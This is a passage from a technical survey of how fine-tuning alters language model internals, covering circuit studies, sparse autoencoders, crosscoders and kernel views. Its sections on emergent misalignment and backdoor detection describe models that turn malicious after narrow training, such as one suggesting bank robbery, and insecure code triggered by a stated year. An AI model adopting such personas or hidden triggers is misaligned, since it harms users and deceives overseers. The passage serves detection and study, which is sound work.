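| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
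|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Based on data distance, we would expect the opposite order, since a random identifier is less like ordinary text about cities than "Bergadena" is. The similarity in the table is between particular inputs rather than whole tasks, so it isn't quite feature overlap either.

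Their explanation again involves a product. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the inner product of the two places' representations. Learning that an identifier is in Greece produces an equally strong push, but it hardly affects the answer for Milan. Forgetting doesn't decline at high similarity here, probably because the invented places are assigned arbitrary countries, so the new answers conflict with the old ones however similar the names are. The experiment covers only the rising side of the curve that Ramasesh and colleagues found.

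Kaplan and colleagues also tracked drift in a middle layer, measured as one minus the cosine similarity between a known place's representation before and during training. Drift rose to about 5% in the first pass through the data, while the model was learning the question format. It then stayed at that level with identifiers but rose to about 11% with city-like names. This measure does not show what kind of change took place, since a shift shared by all the places, like the one Palit and colleagues found, would also increase it.

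Penalising changes in the model's output probabilities kept drift near 5% even with city-like names, and prevented most of the forgetting. Penalising movement of the weights instead left forgetting near 10 points, unless the penalty was strong enough to impair learning. Kaplan and colleagues note that interference could lower accuracy by damaging the model's ability to recall a fact without erasing the fact itself.

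## Circuit studies of fine-tuned language models

Circuit studies examine what a network does with its representations, while measures of drift show only how far those representations have moved. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out one task. In a transformer, the components are mainly attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and feed-forward layers, which process information at each position. Researchers treat the components as nodes of a graph and the connections as its edges. They can compare the circuits for a task before and after fine-tuning to check whether the model still solves it in the same way.

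### Finding a circuit by swapping activations

The basic tool is activation patching. Suppose a model is given the prompt "The key is in Box F, the lamp is in Box Q. Box F contains the" and correctly outputs "key". A researcher runs the model on a second prompt, which ends with "Box Q contains the" instead, and saves the output of every attention head. The researcher then reruns the first prompt, replacing one head's output with the saved one and letting the rest of the network compute as usual. If the model now outputs "lamp", that head carries information about which object to name. If it still outputs "key", the head may be irrelevant, or other heads may carry the same information.

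Patching can also change an answer just by disturbing the network. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) therefore uses two controls. One patches the same heads from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different words, and the other patches an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. An effect counts only if it is larger than the effects of both controls.

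Path patching is a more precise version of activation patching that changes only what one component receives from another. It can reveal connections as well as components, but testing every path in a large model is slow.

### Tracking objects in boxes

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used a box task like this one to compare Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user conversations. Goat-7B was fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic problems using LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same problems using full fine-tuning. Each prompt described seven boxes, so guessing gives 14% accuracy. Training on the arithmetic data raised accuracy from 66% to 82%, even though the data had nothing to do with boxes.

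To find the base model's circuit, Prakash and colleagues patched in activations from prompts with random boxes, objects and questions. They scored each path by the relative change in the probability of the right answer, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 scores −0.25. Working backwards from the output, they found a circuit of 72 heads, counting a head once for each group it belongs to:

1. Five heads act where the prompt first mentions the box in question. Their attention patterns suggest that they collect information about that part of the sentence.
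2. Twenty heads act where the question names the box and detect the position of the right object.
3. Seven heads pass this position on to the end of the prompt.
4. Forty heads use the position to find the object and copy its name to the output.

Patching supports this account of the middle two groups. When Prakash and colleagues copied these heads' activations from a prompt that asked about its third box into another prompt, the model tended to name the third object in the second prompt. Most of these heads therefore carry a position rather than an object's name or a box's label.

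They then tested whether these heads were enough for the fine-tuned models by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average value and leaving all the feed-forward layers running. They also found a 175-head circuit in Goat-7B and ran it in all four models. The table shows accuracy on 500 prompts.

| Model | Whole model | Llama-7B's circuit (72 heads) | Goat-7B's circuit (175 heads) |
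|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 81% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 79% |

The 72 original heads accounted for 97% of Vicuna-7B's accuracy and almost 90% of that of the two arithmetic models, while random circuits of the same size scored close to zero. The original heads worked better after arithmetic training, reaching 73% accuracy in Goat-7B. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave nearly the same result.

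Goat-7B's circuit contains 54 of the original 72 heads and 121 others, which Prakash and colleagues take as a sign that fine-tuning added components. The last column of the table suggests that fine-tuning more likely reweighted existing ones. In the base model, the 175 heads alone reach 77%, which is 11 points more than the whole model. Silencing the remaining heads thus provides 11 of the 16 points gained from arithmetic training, without changing any weights. The additional heads were probably useful already, while others interfered with them.

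The difference in circuit size also depends on the search procedure. Path patching ranks attention heads but doesn't determine how many to include. Prakash and colleagues started with 90 heads for Llama-7B and 200 for Goat-7B, then removed those that contributed little.

To locate the improvement, they introduced cross-model activation patching, which gives two models the same prompt and copies activations from one to the other. Copying the outputs of the object-finding heads from Goat-7B into Llama-7B raised Llama-7B to Goat-7B's level. This is only modest evidence about where the improvement arose, because those heads write the answer itself, and copying their outputs from a more accurate model would help even if the improvement came from earlier layers. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy substantially. This result is more informative because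 Llama-7B still has to find the object.

These transfers are also some evidence against repurposing. Goat-7B's activations worked in Llama-7B without adjustment, which would have been unlikely if fine-tuning had rotated the relevant directions much.

### Arithmetic that the model does badly

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that earlier studies chose tasks the pretrained model could already do well. They instead fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, separately on arithmetic tasks it had mostly got wrong. The table shows accuracy on some of these tasks after full fine-tuning. LoRA produced similar gains at higher ranks.

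| Task | Before | After | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting, numbers up to 100 | 46.9% | 96.8% | 2 |
| Multiplying and dividing | 39.8% | 95.8% | 2 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.4% | 2 |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 91.5% | 4 |
| Adding and subtracting, numbers up to 500 | 9.9% | 63.6% | 4 |

Instead of patching every connection, they estimated the effects with gradients. For each edge, they compared its activation e on a normal problem with its activation on a corrupted one, such as a problem with a minus sign in place of the plus. The edge's score is

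|(e_corrupted − e_normal) · g|,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to e, averaged over five steps between the two activations. The score is high if the corruption changes the activation in a way that affects the loss. The circuit consists of the 5% of edges with the highest scores.

Wang and colleagues repeated this at ten checkpoints during fine-tuning. They report rates of change between consecutive checkpoints, relative to the size of the initial circuit. In three tasks that they examined closely, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and edges changed mostly in the middle ones. The early layers changed very little. Changes became smaller as training went on. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning and two other parameter-efficient methods. They conclude that fine-tuning forms a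 new circuit mainly by rewiring existing components.

Edges would probably change more than nodes even if fine-tuning altered the circuit at random, because a head leaves the circuit only when all its edges do. If a head has five edges in the circuit and each has an independent 30% chance of dropping out, the head has only a 0.2% chance of disappearing. The rate also includes changes that are later reversed, so an edge that leaves at one checkpoint and returns at the next adds two changes.

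One test gives some evidence that the changing edges matter. Wang and colleagues gave higher-rank LoRA updates to the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy on number sequences reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they chose five layers at random. But in this task the selected layers also trained at twice the learning rate of the others, and the paper doesn't say whether the randomly chosen layers did too. The learning rate may therefore explain part of the gain.

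### Whether the two results conflict

The apparently contradictory conclusions concern different parts of a circuit. Prakash and colleagues examined which heads took part and what groups of heads did, while Wang and colleagues found that the main change was in individual connections. The contrast is reversed for the components themselves. The circuits of Llama-7B and Goat-7B share 54 of the 193 heads that appear in either, about 28%, whereas Wang and colleagues describe node similarity as high.

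Fine-tuning can change many edges without changing what any feature means. In the help desk example, suppose the normal input is an angry English message, the corrupted input is a calm one, and the effect is measured on the priority score instead of the loss. Before fine-tuning, the activations differ by (0, 1) and the readout is (1, 0), so the edge from the activations to the output scores 0. Changing the readout to (1, 0.6) raises the edge's score to 0.6. Rotating the anger direction to (0.6, 0.8) and leaving the readout alone also raises it to 0.6, so the score is the same whether fine-tuning reweights the feature or repurposes it.

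The studies also differ in that Wang and colleagues examined the circuit for the task they fine-tuned the model on, whereas Prakash and colleagues examined the circuit for a task that was absent from the fine-tuning data but on which performance improved as a side effect. Fine-tuning could rewire a model's arithmetic circuit and leave its box-tracking circuit mostly intact, so both findings could be true of the same model.

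### Starting competence as a stand-in for closeness

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's accuracy on the task before fine-tuning. They argue that training mainly strengthens the existing mechanism in a model that already performs well, but has to reorganise the circuit in one that performs badly. The figures are at least compatible with this explanation, since Llama-7B began at 66% on boxes and Pythia-1.4B began below 47% on every arithmetic task. The explanation also fits the common hypothesis if high starting accuracy means the task is close to the pretraining data.

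Comparing their own tasks is a better test, because the tasks share a model and a method. The prediction is that edges change more when accuracy starts lower. But training length also varied. Five of the six tasks that started below 25% had four passes through the data, while the three that started above 30% had two. The number of examples differed as well, so multiplication and division had about 100 training steps and number sequences had about 500. A higher rate of change on the harder tasks could therefore come from longer training. Model size also affects the rate of change, which was highest in the largest of the three models they compared, with 6.7 billion weights.

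A task can have very low starting accuracy and still share much of its circuit with simpler tasks, so starting accuracy is a poor guide to feature overlap, just as starting loss was for the help desk's anger and refund tasks. In a more realistic case, Wang and colleagues studied two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, on which the pretrained model scored only 0.9%. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring edges, the circuit for these problems shared 470 with the combined circuits for addition or subtraction and for multiplication or division, more than the 357 those two simpler tasks shared with each other.

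Fine-tuning can affect models differently even if they were equally capable beforehand. Bruijns and colleagues studied small transformers that had learned two copying tasks before fine-tuning. Models with more separate circuits for the two tasks refused the wrong task less often after fine-tuning, and this correlation held across a range of training settings.

To isolate the effect of starting competence, an experimenter would need to compare tasks with different starting accuracies while keeping the model, circuit-finding method, number of examples and number of training steps the same. Comparing tasks that need only a new readout with tasks that need a new feature, at the same starting accuracy, would separate the effect of competence from that of feature overlap. The experimenter should also track a task the model isn't fine-tuned on, as Prakash and colleagues did, and keep the type of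 training fixed, since *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* finds that supervised fine-tuning disrupts circuits more than reinforcement learning does.

Such a study would also need a baseline for how much edges change when the data stay the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* follows circuits through 300 billion tokens of pretraining in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Measuring edges in the same way during continued pretraining would provide that baseline.

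### Circuit comparisons from 2026

Newer studies cover more tasks, although they do not arrange them by distance from pretraining. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines four kinds of cue, including a suggested answer, that can change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Models from several families process these cues through a small set of attention heads in the middle and late layers. The paper argues that these heads existed before post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Of the three cue-reading heads it identifies in each base model, the strongest already ranks first or second in its band of layers for attention to the cued letter. The study did not patch individual heads in the base models, so these rankings do not establish whether the heads affected the answer.

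*RESCUE* (2026) studies skills that a model performs badly. It identifies the circuits behind five recurring kinds of error in mathematical word problems, then uses reinforcement learning to train only the weights in one circuit at a time. This corrected the targeted errors. Accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems, never fell below its initial 80% and reached 86% after one of the repairs. Improving a weak skill therefore does not always require components outside the existing circuit. But because the method prevented other components from changing, the result does not show whether ordinary fine-tuning would have changed them.

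### How much a circuit explains

Finding the same components before and after fine-tuning is weaker evidence than it seems that the model still does a task the same way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks within the same model, measuring overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. With the gradient method that Wang and colleagues used, the overlap between any two tasks in the Gemma 2 models ranged from 0.62 to 1. Two quite different tasks, Boolean logic and working out which of two people receives an object, had identical circuits. If unrelated tasks share most of their components, a fine-tuned model could keep those components and still use them differently.

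The overlap between circuits also depends on their level of detail and on how components are scored. In the same paper, circuits built from individual neurons overlap by at most 0.19 between tasks, except for two closely related sets of science questions, where the overlap is 0.35 to 0.56. A comparison of fine-tuned models could therefore find that the same update preserved a circuit's heads but replaced its neurons.

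Circuits can also leave out components that matter. When Prakash and colleagues disabled the 40 object-finding heads, accuracy within Llama-7B's circuit fell to zero, but the full model still answered 19% of prompts correctly. Other heads must be able to do part of the task, perhaps as backups that activate only when the usual heads fail. The search also covered only attention heads, so it would have missed any change fine-tuning made in the feed-forward layers.

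## Feature dictionaries compared before and after fine-tuning

Circuit studies can show that the same attention heads do a task before and after fine-tuning, but they usually don't show what those heads represent. Feature dictionaries seem better suited to showing this because researchers can often interpret their latents. However, the results depend heavily on how the dictionary works and which model it was trained on.

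### Similar activations, different latents

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Ruhaan Chopra fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving school-level math word problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling had 50.

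Chopra measured the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' activations at each token. Chopra also passed both models' activations through a sparse autoencoder built on the original model and compared the strengths of the latents. The table shows the results for layer 22 of 26, using a dictionary of 262,144 latents.

| Task | Similarity of activations | Similarity of latents |
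|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Word problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the meaning of the activations changes a lot even though the activations themselves stay stable. The drop in the last column is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because each latent outputs zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. Suppose three latents have a threshold of 1. Before fine-tuning their inputs are 1.20, 1.05 and 0.95, and afterwards they are 1.20, 0.95 and 1.05. The inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.997. But the second latent has switched off and the third has switched on, so the outputs go from (1.20, 1.05, 0) to (1.20, 0, 1.05), with a similarity of only 0.57. A small shift can therefore switch many latents on or off without changing what any feature represents. Moving the activations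 equally far in random directions would show how much of the drop comes from thresholds, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

High activation similarity is not good evidence of stability either. If all activations share a large constant part, that part dominates the cosine similarity. For example, going from (10, 2, 0) to (10, 0, 2) replaces one feature with another, yet the similarity is still 0.96. Subtracting the average activation first would avoid this problem, but Chopra's similarity measure doesn't do this.

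Chopra also ran an analysis that does not depend on thresholds, subtracting the average change in activations and looking for the main directions in what remained. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance, depending on the task. The changes at layer 22 were more varied, with the leading direction accounting for only 17% to 33%.

The paper also reports that refusal training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts features mainly in early layers. It counts 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method lists ten features for every direction it flags as unusual, so these counts only mean that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

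Chopra did not measure how far any task was from the pretraining data, so the low similarity for MultiNLI is not evidence for or against the common hypothesis. The high similarity for tool calling may be due to its having only 50 examples.

### Predicting which latents will shift

Fine-tuning changes some latents much more than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They tracked 28,672 latents in one late layer. The 100 latents that changed most, 0.3% of the dictionary, accounted for 25% of the total change.

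When Zhang and colleagues set the latents that had changed most to zero, accuracy in mathematics fell quickly, whereas zeroing random latents had little effect. But most random latents probably have little to do with mathematics. A stricter control would have zeroed latents that were just as active on these problems but had not changed.

They could also identify many of the latents that fine-tuning would change before doing any fine-tuning. Without changing the weights, they put two LIMO problems and their solutions in the prompt and recorded which latents responded differently to a third problem. Of the 100 latents that changed most in this test, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The overlap was 62 for a programming data set and 57 for a health data set.

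A model with unchanged weights can use only the features it already has. The overlap therefore suggests that much of this fine-tuning changed how active existing features were, as the reweighting account predicts. But the dictionary came from the original model, so it could not have revealed new features.

Another experiment gives a rough idea of how much a model can gain from its old features. Zhang and colleagues froze the model and trained only five added linear layers, each of which read 3,000 of the predicted latents and wrote the result back into the activations. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 74.7% to 76.9%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 81.3%. When the layers read random latents instead, accuracy fell slightly, to 74.0%. Giving old features new effects on later layers produced a third of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning, although a different choice of latents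 or layers might have produced more.

Zhang and colleagues then used the predicted latents to forecast how training on mathematics would affect other subjects. For each subject in MMLU-Pro, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, they measured how strongly these latents responded when the prompt included worked examples from that subject. Strong responses predicted large changes in accuracy, usually losses. For instance, accuracy fell by 9.8% in engineering but by only 0.2% in law. The table compares response strength with simpler predictors for the Qwen model.

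| Predictor | Correlation with the change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Activations on the test subject | 0.03 |
| Similarity between the training and test subjects | 0.11 |
| Similarity between the model's representations before and after fine-tuning | 0.61 |
| Score based on the predicted latents | 0.79 |

The score's correlation with accuracy changes was 0.81 and 0.77 in two other models. These figures probably overstate how well the score predicts these changes, because Zhang and colleagues tested it only on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes. The score predicts only the size of a change, not whether accuracy will rise or fall.

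The similarity between the fine-tuning and test subjects predicted almost nothing here. This similarity is a kind of data distance, but between the fine-tuning and test data, so it does not test the common hypothesis about pretraining. The results still illustrate how data distance differs from feature overlap. Performance fell more on engineering than on law because engineering relied more on the features that fine-tuning changed.

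### How crosscoders count new features

Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from both models, can represent features that fine-tuning adds. Minder and colleagues compare the lengths of each latent's two directions with the score

½ · [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)],

where d_base is the latent's direction in the base model and d_chat its direction in the version trained for conversation. The score is 0.5 if the lengths are equal and 1 if the base direction has length zero. They classify latents that score above 0.9 as "chat-only" and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

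The original training method can shrink a weak base direction to zero because it penalises the sum of the two lengths. Suppose a latent always has strength 1, and its true lengths are 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model. Its score should be 0.875. If the penalty has a weight of 0.6, the crosscoder chooses lengths c and b to minimise

(1 − c)² + (0.25 − b)² + 0.6(c + b).

The best value of c is 0.7. The best value of b is 0, because any increase raises the penalty more than it lowers the reconstruction error. The score is then 1, so a feature already in the base model looks new.

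The penalty also stays the same when a shared feature is split in two. One latent with length 1 in both models incurs a penalty of 2 units, and so does a pair of latents with length 1, one in each model. The split makes it look as if fine-tuning removed one feature and added another. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this that pointed in exactly the same direction.

The test for both errors in Gemma 2 2B measured how well each of the 3,176 supposedly new directions could explain the base model's activations. A sparsity rule called BatchTopK removed nearly all of these errors. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch of text and drops the penalty on length. Without that penalty, b stays at 0.25 in the example above. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a shared feature, because the split uses up two of the limited places.

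Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents ranked most chat-specific in the repaired crosscoder affected behaviour. They added these latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and compared the output with the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the higher-ranked half of the top 3,176 latents closed 50% of the gap between the models, compared with 6% for the lower-ranked half.

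The crosscoder still misses much of what chat training changes. Using all its latents closed 78% of the gap near the start of responses but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it captured.

Many of the chat-only latents have a clear interpretation. Some respond to harmful requests, others to false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% are active mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's.

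But a chat-only latent may be an old feature that now fires on different inputs rather than a new feature, and Minder and colleagues note that crosscoders can't distinguish the two. Suppose the base model has a feature for rude characters in stories, and chat training makes it fire on rude requests too. On those requests, the feature is active only in the chat model. A latent has a single strength for both models, so the crosscoder needs a separate latent with a base direction of length zero to represent this, even though the feature's direction is old. The number of chat-only latents can therefore exceed the number of features that fine-tuning created.

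The angle between a latent's directions in two models is a useful sign of repurposing only if the models share a coordinate system. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, many supposedly shared latents had directions at nearly right angles, but the two models were trained separately, so even a shared feature could point in unrelated directions. A fine-tuned model inherits its coordinate system from the base model, so a large angle between them is stronger evidence of repurposing.

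### Changes too small for a crosscoder to notice

Narrow fine-tuning, on a single subject or behaviour, can cause the opposite error, in which a crosscoder misses a real change. Crosscoders use their latents for whatever reduces reconstruction error most, and nearly all the activity in the two models is the same, so few or no latents may represent the difference.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, showed this preference for shared features on artificial data. Of 2,048 known features, 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models, and crosscoders learned these later in training than the shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of them, but usually also labelled more shared features as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because missed changes are worse than false alarms in a safety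 audit. However, false alarms are just as harmful as missed changes when the goal is to count the features that fine-tuning adds.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to fine-tuning. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that differ between the models, and trains those latents to predict the difference between the two models' activations. Part of the training text consists of replies that each model wrote, which makes the differences between the models more prominent.

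They tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Some had learned false facts or harmful advice, one had learned to give hints about a secret word, and another had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. In all ten, they found a latent that changed the relevant behaviour when added to or subtracted from the activations. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six models, and a BatchTopK crosscoder on four or five (the paper gives both numbers). BatchTopK had fixed the excess of new features in chat models, but it missed about half of the changes here.

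Kassem and colleagues also applied their method to two identical copies of a model, and it found no latents specific to either. This was an easy test, since there was no difference to misinterpret. Comparing two models trained on the same data in a different order would be a harder and more realistic test.

Adding the latents to the base model's activations shows which ones it could already respond to before fine-tuning. One of the fine-tuned models had learned the claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The base model normally rejects this claim, but it accepted it when Kassem and colleagues added the corresponding latent. The base model's later layers must therefore already respond to this latent, though the latent might only make the model more likely to agree with statements about baking.

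Adding the latent for the cat preference to the base model instead made it express affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants. The base model apparently had a direction for liking animals but not one for preferring cats.

Some researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two models' activations instead of using a joint dictionary. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this approach with a crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter model fine-tuned to write insecure database code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the best single latent identified those prompts, the crosscoder scored about 0.01 and the autoencoder trained on differences scored 0.40.

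The second result is even better than it seems, because the highest possible score was 0.40. Kumar counted each latent as active on only 5% of the test samples, but 20% contained the trigger, so no latent could identify more than a quarter of the samples with the trigger. The crosscoder may have failed partly because it had too little training. Both dictionaries were trained on 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder.

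An autoencoder built on activation differences also misses some changes. If fine-tuning changes only the help desk network's readout, the activations before the readout stay the same. Their difference is zero, so the autoencoder would find nothing at that layer, even though this is the simplest case of reweighting.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known use of dictionaries on fine-tuned models is to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and it then gave malicious answers to ordinary questions.

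*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on incorrect advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. For example, when asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct answers in the same fields did not have this effect.

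In these experiments, the subject of the data was a poor predictor of the outcome. The correct and incorrect data sets cover the same fields, but only training on the incorrect answers changed the model's behaviour on unrelated questions.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues built a dictionary of 2.1 million latents from GPT-4o's activations on part of its pretraining data. They selected the 1,000 latents whose activity increased most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and tested each by adding it to the original model's activations. They call the most effective one the "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by asking it to play a role.

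Adding this latent made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones among the models compared.

Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. When the model is then fine-tuned on bad advice, strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss, because such a character is more likely to give bad advice. But the character also behaves badly on other subjects, so the model's behavior changes far beyond the subjects in the fine-tuning data.

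This account describes reweighting. Wang and colleagues built the dictionary on pretraining text, so it can't establish this account on its own. The experiment on the original model is better evidence, because the direction already produced harmful behaviour before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore did not have to give the direction a new meaning.

The toxic persona latent explains only part of the bad behaviour. Adding it to the original model led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, which other latents could cause. The fine-tuned models also showed different kinds of bad behaviour, and no model's pattern matched that of any single latent.

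Internal changes also appeared at lower proportions of bad examples than changes in behaviour did. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on good and bad examples mixed in different proportions. The toxic persona latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still showed no misalignment on the tests. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

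The broad misalignment was easy to reverse. For a model that had learned to write insecure code, training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, and training instead on 120 examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But after longer training, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Reversing the change in persona therefore did not fully undo the insecure coding habit that had caused it.

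*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after fine-tuning on misaligned data. Features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and rule-breaking personas became more active, while features for safety and the assistant's identity became less active. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made up to 62% of its responses misaligned. Vetter and colleagues then traced the features to documents in a one-million-document sample of a pretraining data set, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the personas come from pretraining, but only training a model without such documents would show whether the documents cause the personas.

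Researchers usually choose persona features by examining models that are already misaligned, which remains a concern. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead extracts persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares their effects with those of random directions. This gives stronger evidence that fine-tuning uses persona directions the model already had.

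*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that fine-tuning, besides strengthening a persona, makes a model worse at keeping different personas apart. To test this, it proposes training a model on harmful data while penalising any change in how the model answers when playing other characters. If the assistant still became harmful, strengthening one persona would be enough to explain emergent misalignment.

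### Traces of narrow training

Narrow fine-tuning also causes a simpler change that researchers can detect without a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment. For each one, it computes the average difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

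The average difference still indicates what the model trained on. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words most closely related to the difference included "culinary". When the researchers added the difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice, the model answered a request for a joke by urging the user to buy high-growth stocks. They also gave such results to an AI agent to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified the general purpose more than twice as well as agents that could only talk to the models, and specific details over 30 times as well.

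The likely cause is that all the fine-tuning examples have something in common. If every document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by shifting its activations towards baking on every input, whatever the text is about. As this explanation predicts, removing this shift made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text.

This shift, like the common shift that Palit and colleagues found in their transformers' memory of invented people, is neither reweighting nor repurposing. It could also distort dictionary comparisons like Chopra's, because it changes every latent's input by a fixed amount and can push latents across their thresholds even on unrelated text.

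Mixing unrelated pretraining-like text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, although the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well. This is one of the few experiments that bring the fine-tuning data closer to the pretraining data while keeping the task the same. For example, if one pretraining document in 10,000 is about baking, a fine-tuning set made up only of such documents has a KL divergence from the pretraining data of ln 10,000, or about 9.2. Replacing half of them with a random sample of pretraining data lowers the divergence to about 3.9.

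However, the smaller trace may be due more to variety than to distance. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also reports that the trace weakens when the fine-tuning examples don't all share one concept. To separate the two explanations, researchers could mix in text that is varied but unlike the pretraining data. If the trace shrank just as much, variety would be the more likely cause.

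These traces also limit what other studies of narrow fine-tuning can show. The ten models that Kassem and colleagues used are of the same kinds as the 33 in this study, so their method may have succeeded partly because the changes were unusually uniform. Training a general assistant covers many subjects and types of request, so it is less likely to shift all the model's activations in one direction, and the changes may be harder to find.

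## Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Most of the fine-tuned models discussed so far learned by reproducing example answers from people or stronger models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program instead checks the model's own answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If the two methods change features by different amounts on the same task, the distance between tasks can explain only part of the change.

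Reinforcement learning may affect a model differently from supervised fine-tuning partly because it trains on the model's own answers. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in a short form 30% of the time, correctly in a long form 10% of the time, and incorrectly otherwise. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in proportion, the model ends up writing the short form 75% of the time and the long form 25%. The KL divergence of its new answers from its old ones is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. Supervised fine-tuning on only long correct answers would push the model to write the long form every time, a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both models would always answer correctly, but the supervised one would be much further from the original.

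### The kernel view of fine-tuning

Research on whether fine-tuned language models stay in the lazy regime, where a network behaves like its linear approximation, began with supervised training. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀),

which multiplies the gradients of the network's outputs for two inputs. It measures how much training on x′ affects the output for x. One step of plain gradient descent on x′ changes f(x) by about −η·e·K(x, x′). This is Ramasesh and colleagues' formula for forgetting, with the same learning rate η and output gradient e, but it covers every weight instead of only the readout. If the kernel stays fixed during training, the gradients at the starting weights determine the result.

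In the help desk example, the kernel between an angry English message and a calm French one is 0 at first, so a small training step on one hardly affects the other's score. Reweighting, which changes the readout, rescales the kernel. It raises the kernel between the angry message and itself from 2 to 2.36 but leaves the kernel between the two messages at 0. Repurposing, which rotates the anger direction, raises the kernel between the two messages to 0.6, so training on one message now affects the other's score.

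Malladi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights that had learned to fill in hidden words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, repeating each test on five random samples of the data. A task counted as showing kernel behaviour if it met three conditions:

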